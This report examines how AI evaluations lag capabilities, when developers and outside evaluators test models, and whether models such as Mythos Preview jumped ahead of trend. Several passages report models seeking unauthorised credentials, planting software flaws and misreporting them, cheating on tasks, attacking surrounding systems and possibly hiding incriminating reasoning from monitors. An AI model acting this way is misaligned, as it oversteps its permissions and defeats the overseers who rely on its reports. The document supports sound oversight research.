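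Testers can't yet use AI to make test-writing speed up along with everything else. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers, who scored the results, considered none of them useful.

### Asking the staff instead

Anthropic ran into the same problem with its own tests in early 2026. It had used automated tests to rule out the next level of research ability in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 got the maximum score on them. To decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached that level, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no.

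The survey is weak evidence, even if every answer was sincere. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to about 17% of Anthropic's researchers could still have thought the answer was yes, at 95% confidence. The researchers could also judge the model only by what they had seen it do, so a survey has the same weakness as a test with limited elicitation.

METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument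 did not consider that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, well before it automated research completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and that conclusion was probably right. But METR relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone.

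METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same risk, using non-public evidence from inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. This kind of evidence has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark does. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

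### Steady, growing or alternating

The history of METR's suite does not look much like a constant lag.

| Date | What METR could measure |
|---|---|
| **March 2025** | METR publishes its first time horizons |
| **December 2025** | For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval is 4.4 times the estimate |
| **January 2026** | With more long tasks, the same figure falls to 2.3 |
| **February 2026** | The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours |
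| **May 2026** | METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable |
| **November 2026** | METR adds much longer and more open-ended tasks |

The lag between evaluations and capabilities repeatedly grows and shrinks. Once models score near the maximum on a test suite, it cannot reveal new abilities, so the lag can grow by a month every month. It shrinks when testers introduce a harder suite.

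Whether the lag also grows over the long run depends on how long a test suite lasts compared with how long it takes to replace. Suppose testers release a new suite once a year, and each suite can measure models up to three doublings beyond the best model at the time. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, the suite lasts 10.8 months, and testers can't measure the best models for the remaining 1.2. If progress becomes one and a half times as fast, so that capabilities double every 2.4 months, the suite lasts only 7.2 months and the gap grows fourfold, to 4.8 months.

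METR's first suite gave fairly useful estimates for most of a year, and the enlarged one for only weeks. This difference is weak evidence of a growing lag because the second suite was an extension of the first, using tasks from an existing collection. The November suite will be a better guide, but it is too new to judge.

Retesting old models gives a rough idea of how large the errors were. With the January suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a difference of nearly three months of progress at the rate since 2023. But its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, so the old suite had overstated some models' abilities and understated others'. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Once companies retire models, testers can't use them to check how far their tests had fallen behind.

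Saturation may matter less than all this suggests. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task. If the task is dangerous, full marks should lead a developer to add safeguards, and the test has served its purpose. A test has to be accurate around the danger threshold, but its accuracy far above that matters much less. If the threshold were a time horizon of 8 hours, a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours would be good enough. If it were 100 hours, models would spend more than nine months beyond the suite's reliable range before reaching the threshold, at the current doubling time.

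This is a good reply for any single threshold, but developers' frameworks usually have several levels, so a developer whose model has passed one soon needs a test for the next. Harder tests keep arriving, as METR's two extensions in 2026 show, but evaluators worry about the time between them.

A perfect score on tidy tasks can also exaggerate how well a model would do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Benchmarks may exaggerate hacking ability less, because an attacker, like an automated test, can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

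## When models are tested relative to use and release

Even a hard enough test gives no warning if testers run it too late. By the time a developer publishes a model's test results, its staff may have used the model for weeks, and a thief may have had a chance to copy it.

### Four dates for every model

Four dates help to show who faced a model's dangers before tests could reveal them:

- First internal use is the day the developer's staff, or AI agents working for them, begin to use the model for real work.
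- Dangerous-capability testing starts when testers first look for severe abilities in the model or in an unfinished version of it.
- Release is the day people outside the company get the model, even if only a few partners do.
- Publication is the day the developer or an outside evaluator makes test results public.

These dates can be imprecise. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model, but ran expert red-teaming and trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. Published results can also change. OpenAI published its results for Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised them twice that month, once to correct a misconfigured health test.

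A model is at risk of theft as soon as training produces something worth stealing, which can be before anyone uses it. That risk depends on how soon the developer learns from tests how much security the model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the versions saved during training. OpenAI strengthened its security once it thought the model might reach the Critical level, so an earlier thief would have faced weaker defences.

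An employee might misuse a model inside the company, or the model might act there against its developer's wishes. For both dangers, the delay that matters is the time from first internal use until tests reveal the problem. Holding back the release does not shorten that time.

Public misuse can't start until release, unless someone steals the model. If a developer tests a model after its staff start using it but before release, and adds safeguards that work, the tests come late for the company but still in time to protect everyone else. Publishing test results late mostly hurts people who need to prepare, such as network defenders, governments, and other developers whose models may soon have the same ability.

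The table gives the four dates for seven models. Most of the dates come from developers' system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety, and from METR's published log. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Fortune.

| Model | First internal use | Start of dangerous-capability testing | Release | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Unknown | Unknown, but before release according to Google | By April 2, 2025 | After April 9, 2025 |
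| **GPT-5** | Unknown | Unknown, but before release | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 (METR) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Unknown | Unknown, but some tests during training | By February 20, 2026 | February 20, 2026 (METR) |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | February 24, 2026 | Unknown, but some tests before February 24 | April 7, 2026, to chosen partners | April 7 (Anthropic), May 8 (METR) |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Unknown | Unknown, but before June 26, 2026 | Limited preview, then general release around July 9, 2026 | June 26 (METR), July 9 (OpenAI's full card) |
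| **GPT-6 Astra** | Unknown, but before August 7, 2026 | Unknown, but before August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026, to a limited group at first | August 7 (first warning), September 3 (full card) |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | Unknown | Unknown | By October 2026 | By October 13, 2026 |

METR publishes estimates only for public models, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 shows that the model was public by February 20. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date Argon's card was last updated, so the card may have appeared earlier.

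The lags in the table vary widely, and the exact date of first internal use is unknown for six of the seven models. The order of events is more regular. Staff use a model before the public does, developers now usually publish their results at release, and outside evaluators publish later unless the developer gave them early access.

### What developers find out before release

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it held a new model back from most staff for a 24-hour alignment review. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready.

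A team ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. They checked whether the model sandbagged on dangerous-capability tests and whether it was willing to steal its own weights, and they replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding tools. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on February 24.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. Its monitoring also caught the model searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. When users asked early versions to find flaws in software, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones, though only in an isolated test environment. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

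Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day of testing. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Testers who look at 1,000 responses have less than a 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000. They would need to look at about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic also struggled to imitate very long work sessions in its automated tests, and the small group with early access used the model in fewer ways than the whole company did later.

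OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use. It then restricts that use for a while before letting staff use the models widely as coding agents. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly appear in a sample that large, but one that occurs once in 500,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing.

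OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during an internal evaluation, so a model can do harm before release, while it is still being tested. Even a well-contained test can produce something dangerous. According to OpenAI, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws during one benchmark and used them in an attack. The company then began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain.

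Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests in 2026 seem to have come early enough to guard against public misuse. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability in time to limit the model to partners who use it for defence, and OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before release. The tests were less timely for use inside the companies. Anthropic's staff used versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and this use revealed the model's most reckless behaviour, which the review beforehand had not found.

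These were failures to predict the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A developer whose capability evaluations are up to date can therefore still learn about a danger late. The two kinds of failure are connected, because Anthropic attributes the added risk from Mythos Preview mainly to its greater capability. By Anthropic's measures, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 but could do more damage when it did.

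### Why outside tests come later

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have usually arrived too late. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model could already have started running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things that testing the model alone can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

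How soon outside results appear depends a great deal on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of GPT-5 as a partnership with OpenAI but lists no partnership for a Google model. METR published the GPT-5 evaluation on the day OpenAI released the model. It added its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro on February 3, 2026, 77 days after the date on Google's model card, and its estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro on April 15, 55 days after the card.

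Outside evaluators who get early access to a model may still publish their results late. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March but published its estimate on May 8, a month after Anthropic announced the model and more than ten weeks after its first internal use. METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it. Outside evaluators' results have come between zero and eleven weeks after release, and for some models they never came.

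GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test can be early and still fail. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. Because Sol cheated so often, METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure, METR's usual method** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
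| **Discard those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these is a good measure of what Sol can do. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top figure is also far beyond the range in which METR's suite is reliable.

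The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than 16 months of normal progress. METR's test therefore couldn't distinguish a model roughly on trend from one that had jumped more than a year ahead.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The trend is reasonable evidence if progress is smooth, but anyone worried about a jump could object that relying on it assumes smooth progress, which the test was supposed to check. The benchmark scores are better evidence against a jump, though they came from the developer.

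METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

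METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected the incidents and told METR about them. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably detect worse problems too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

This worry soon became real with Astra. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 55% of attempts at very hard hacking problems, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Better alignment could explain Astra's cleaner record, and OpenAI reports several other tests that support that explanation. But evaluators would have to see how Astra behaved during training and internal use to rule out better concealment.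 METR says a traditional test just before release can't do this.

### Late and missing results

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its newest models from months to days. With less time, testers can make fewer attempts to draw out a model's abilities, so even if they start before release, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

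Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". If so, the tests came before public use and only the disclosure was late, but outsiders could not check the claim until Google published the card.

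When the card did appear, an AI governance expert called it meagre. Fortune also reported that Google planned a fuller safety report only once per model family, which might leave out versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

Developers have improved since then. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month and covers dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, among other risks. Google DeepMind (2025) also named outside testers of its models, including Apollo Research. Anthropic went further by publishing a long system card for Mythos Preview, which it did not make generally available.

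There are still gaps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, for instance, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

Developers also release some models in stages, which gives testers more time before most people have access. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6 during a limited preview, then published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the general release. The stages were closer together for GPT-6 Astra. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. But OpenAI's August warning had already given defenders nearly four weeks' notice.

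### Models the public has not seen

When a developer publishes test results on the day it releases a model, the public's delay in learning what the model can do is zero if measured from release, but longer if measured from first internal use. In February 2026, the most capable model in Anthropic's first Risk Report was Opus 4.6. That same month, Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The public learned what Mythos Preview could do six weeks later. By then, Anthropic had given it to outside testers, including government organisations, so some officials may have known earlier.

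A six-week delay is fairly short by itself. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six weeks ahead on the trend has a horizon about 30% longer. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than that, since Anthropic describes it as a larger jump than most earlier releases. The length of the delay is therefore a poor guide to how much stronger an internal model is.

A company that delays release because a model is dangerous protects the public from misuse. But if it keeps using the model internally, there is a longer period when thieves could steal the model or the company could lose control of it, while outsiders know only about weaker models. Slower releases could therefore delay the public's knowledge of new capabilities even if the developer tests everything on time.

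### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. In principle, this could let the evaluators see models as early as first internal use, or even training.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

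The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the researchers to bank examiners who work inside the largest banks.

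Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than METR's terms for Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. Even narrow categories can cover a lot, however, judging by how heavily Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment.

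A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can protect the public if a report describes a flaw that criminals could use before OpenAI fixes it, but it also means that people outside learn of the danger later.

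The pilots are short and limited in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether it found no problems or lacked the access to find them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

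NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilots don't meet that pledge, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

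Apollo's pilot could shorten the outside evaluators' delay the most, because its team can watch a model before and during internal use instead of waiting for the final version. But the pilot lasts only four months, so it can follow only the models OpenAI is developing in that time. Apollo and Transluce are both studying how models behave, so their pilots are more likely to give early warning of a loss of control than of a new ability that criminals could misuse.

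## Whether AI capabilities grow steadily or jump

How much to prepare for a jump in AI capabilities depends on how often jumps happen. Analysts measure a jump by fitting a trend line to the scores of earlier models, then dividing the new model's distance above the line on its release date by the line's slope. If scores have risen by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the line, it is four months ahead of the trend.

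### How the choice of measure changes the answer

How far a model is ahead of the trend can depend on whether growth is measured in hours added or in doublings. Understanding AI gives time horizons of about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 four months later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two months after that. At the earlier rate of 3 hours every four months, the last 6 hours should have taken eight months, so Opus 4.6 was six months ahead. But each step was also one doubling, and at the earlier rate of one doubling every four months, Opus 4.6 was only two months ahead. Analysts usually count doublings, because time horizons have followed a fairly steady exponential for years.

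The choice of release date can matter just as much. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 one of about 4 minutes, a difference of three doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, that is about 19 months of progress. If GPT-3.5 is dated to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, three and a half months before GPT-4 came out, GPT-4 would be nearly 16 months ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, which cuts the lead to about 7 months.

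Results also depend on how often developers release models. If a developer waits eight months between releases, its new model will seem like a jump even if it lies exactly on the trend. Epoch AI warns that frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, so it repeated its analysis with scores interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

### Mythos Preview on general tests

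Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but released only to a limited set of partners, is the best recent test of whether capabilities jump. Anthropic measured the model with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

Both indices rely on item response theory, a statistical method for putting test-takers and questions on one scale. In a common version, which Epoch AI used for a separate mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

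*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, one extra unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 98% only to about 99%. Easy tests therefore say little about how good a strong model is. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error.

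Anthropic then calculated a slope ratio. It split the record of its best models at a breakpoint, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the index rose 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the index rose 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after, a ratio of 4.28.

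A simplified example shows why the ratio varies so much. Suppose scores rise by 1 point a month and a developer releases a model every three months. Its next model comes after only two months and scores 8 points more than the last, so it is six months ahead of the trend. If each line simply joins its first and last points, the ratio depends on the breakpoint as follows:

| Breakpoint | Later rise | Slope ratio |
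|---|---|---|
| **Last model before the jump** | 8 points in 2 months | 4.0 |
| **One model earlier** | 11 points in 5 months | 2.2 |
| **Two models earlier** | 14 points in 8 months | 1.75 |

The new model is six months ahead in every row, so the slope ratio is a poor measure of how far a single model has jumped. It is more useful for measuring a lasting change of pace, but that requires data from several later models, and Anthropic had none when it published the figures. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

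Mythos Preview may have been an outlier, because the next model was much closer to the earlier trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, put Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above the line through Opus 4.6 and earlier models, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At that line's slope of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that beat all its earlier ones. That rule makes sense for tracking the strongest model, but it excludes the best evidence that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

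The jump looks smaller when the trend includes other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, rebuilt Epoch AI's index from public scores and put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to two months. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its competitors. A jump by one company matters less to governments if a rival has a model almost as good, but the company's own testers still have to evaluate a model much stronger than its last.

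Even the smaller lead may be an overestimate, because the analysis dated Mythos Preview by its announcement but other models by when the public could use them. Mythos Preview was still not generally available four weeks after it was announced. Dating every model by its first internal use would be fairer, but companies rarely publish those dates.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help with long tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. It finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. If so, Anthropic made some progress sooner than it otherwise would have, and could not keep increasing compute at that rate.

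Anthropic attributes the gains to specific advances by its human researchers, which it won't describe. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with the model as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The model also couldn't have sped up any of its own development that took place before it existed.

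### The evidence on hacking

Mythos Preview drew the most attention for its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

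The May analysis had found almost no jump. It pooled the cybersecurity tests then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the difference in hacking ability between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was hard to see at first. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Also, in May no model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's harder simulated network, Cooling Tower. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

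Many of the first tests were also close to saturated. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic used in each of ten attempts. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was effectively saturated too. CyberGym's instructions don't make clear that a model must use only the flaw it is given, and without that restriction leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time. Newer benchmarks left more room for higher scores. Much of the measured lead came from one of these, ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws in widely used software.

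| Comparison | Estimated lead of Mythos Preview | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only** | 5 to 7 months | Not given |
| **Epoch AI's general index, as rebuilt in May** | 1 to 2 months | −1 to 4.5 months |
| **Cybersecurity tests pooled in May** | 0.75 months | Up to 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |
| **Epoch AI's cyber index in June** | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |

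The evidence is much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write code that takes advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test the second skill, and no unsaturated benchmark tested the first.

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious security flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But companies had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic's defensive programme alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

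In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws, though it could also mean that curl has few left. Epoch AI concludes that the model is probably better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That could still help attackers a great deal, because they would spend less time checking its reports.

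Mythos Preview probably jumped in one dangerous skill, but the size of the jump is uncertain. The low end of the interval is three months, which would be hard to call a jump.

### When a small improvement crosses a line

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an easier test from the UK AI Security Institute, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the first completion was less of a jump than it sounds.

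Both results can be consistent with steady progress. If a model completes each of the 32 steps independently with probability *p*, it completes all of them with probability *p*^32. It would finish about 3% of attempts if it were 90% reliable per step, and 30% if it were a little over 96% reliable. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability when testers count only complete attacks.

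Researchers had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities" a few years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testers can't predict them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

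*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring caused most of the apparent jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers scored arithmetic answers by how close they were to correct, the same models improved smoothly.

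Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests models do no better than chance until their general error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. But testers can sometimes predict such an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) made the ability appear in weaker models by giving them extra training on the task. From this they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have it.

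Partial scores give testers better warning. If they had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have looked no more capable than a model that failed at the first step. But an attacker who completes 28 of 32 steps has not taken over the network, so the all-or-nothing score may be closer to the danger. Harm can therefore jump while ability grows steadily, as Yudkowsky argued about thresholds.

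### Longer records

METR's time horizons cover several years and show no lasting departure from exponential growth as large as the one some people saw in Mythos Preview. However, recent models' horizons have doubled about twice as fast as METR's long-run rate. The horizons are also weak evidence about individual skills such as hacking, because an average over many software tasks might hide a jump in one skill.

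Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused a broader jump in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later results. For three measures, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so this jump is not certain.

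The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. Progress may not have jumped in skills that are harder to check.

Large jumps have happened in other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 37 historical trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps.

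These numbers don't give the probability that a new AI model will jump, partly because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people suggested they might contain a jump. The choice of measure mattered here too. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons made a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy explosives released for their weight, but it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A jump can come from deciding to build something much bigger, as with the *Great Eastern*, and this may be part of what happened with Mythos Preview.

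### When the slope changes

By November 2026, METR had data on later Anthropic models, including unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's index and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

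Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

A one-off jump at Mythos Preview would not explain the data as well as an acceleration. After such a jump, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could believe in a one-off jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well,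 though the result depended on which models the chart included. There may have been both a jump and an acceleration, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI went through earlier. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, so the pace of the best models overall has not doubled twice. METR's lower estimate for all developers fits this explanation. But METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Much of METR's evidence for AI's role is redacted, so outsiders can't easily decide between the two explanations.

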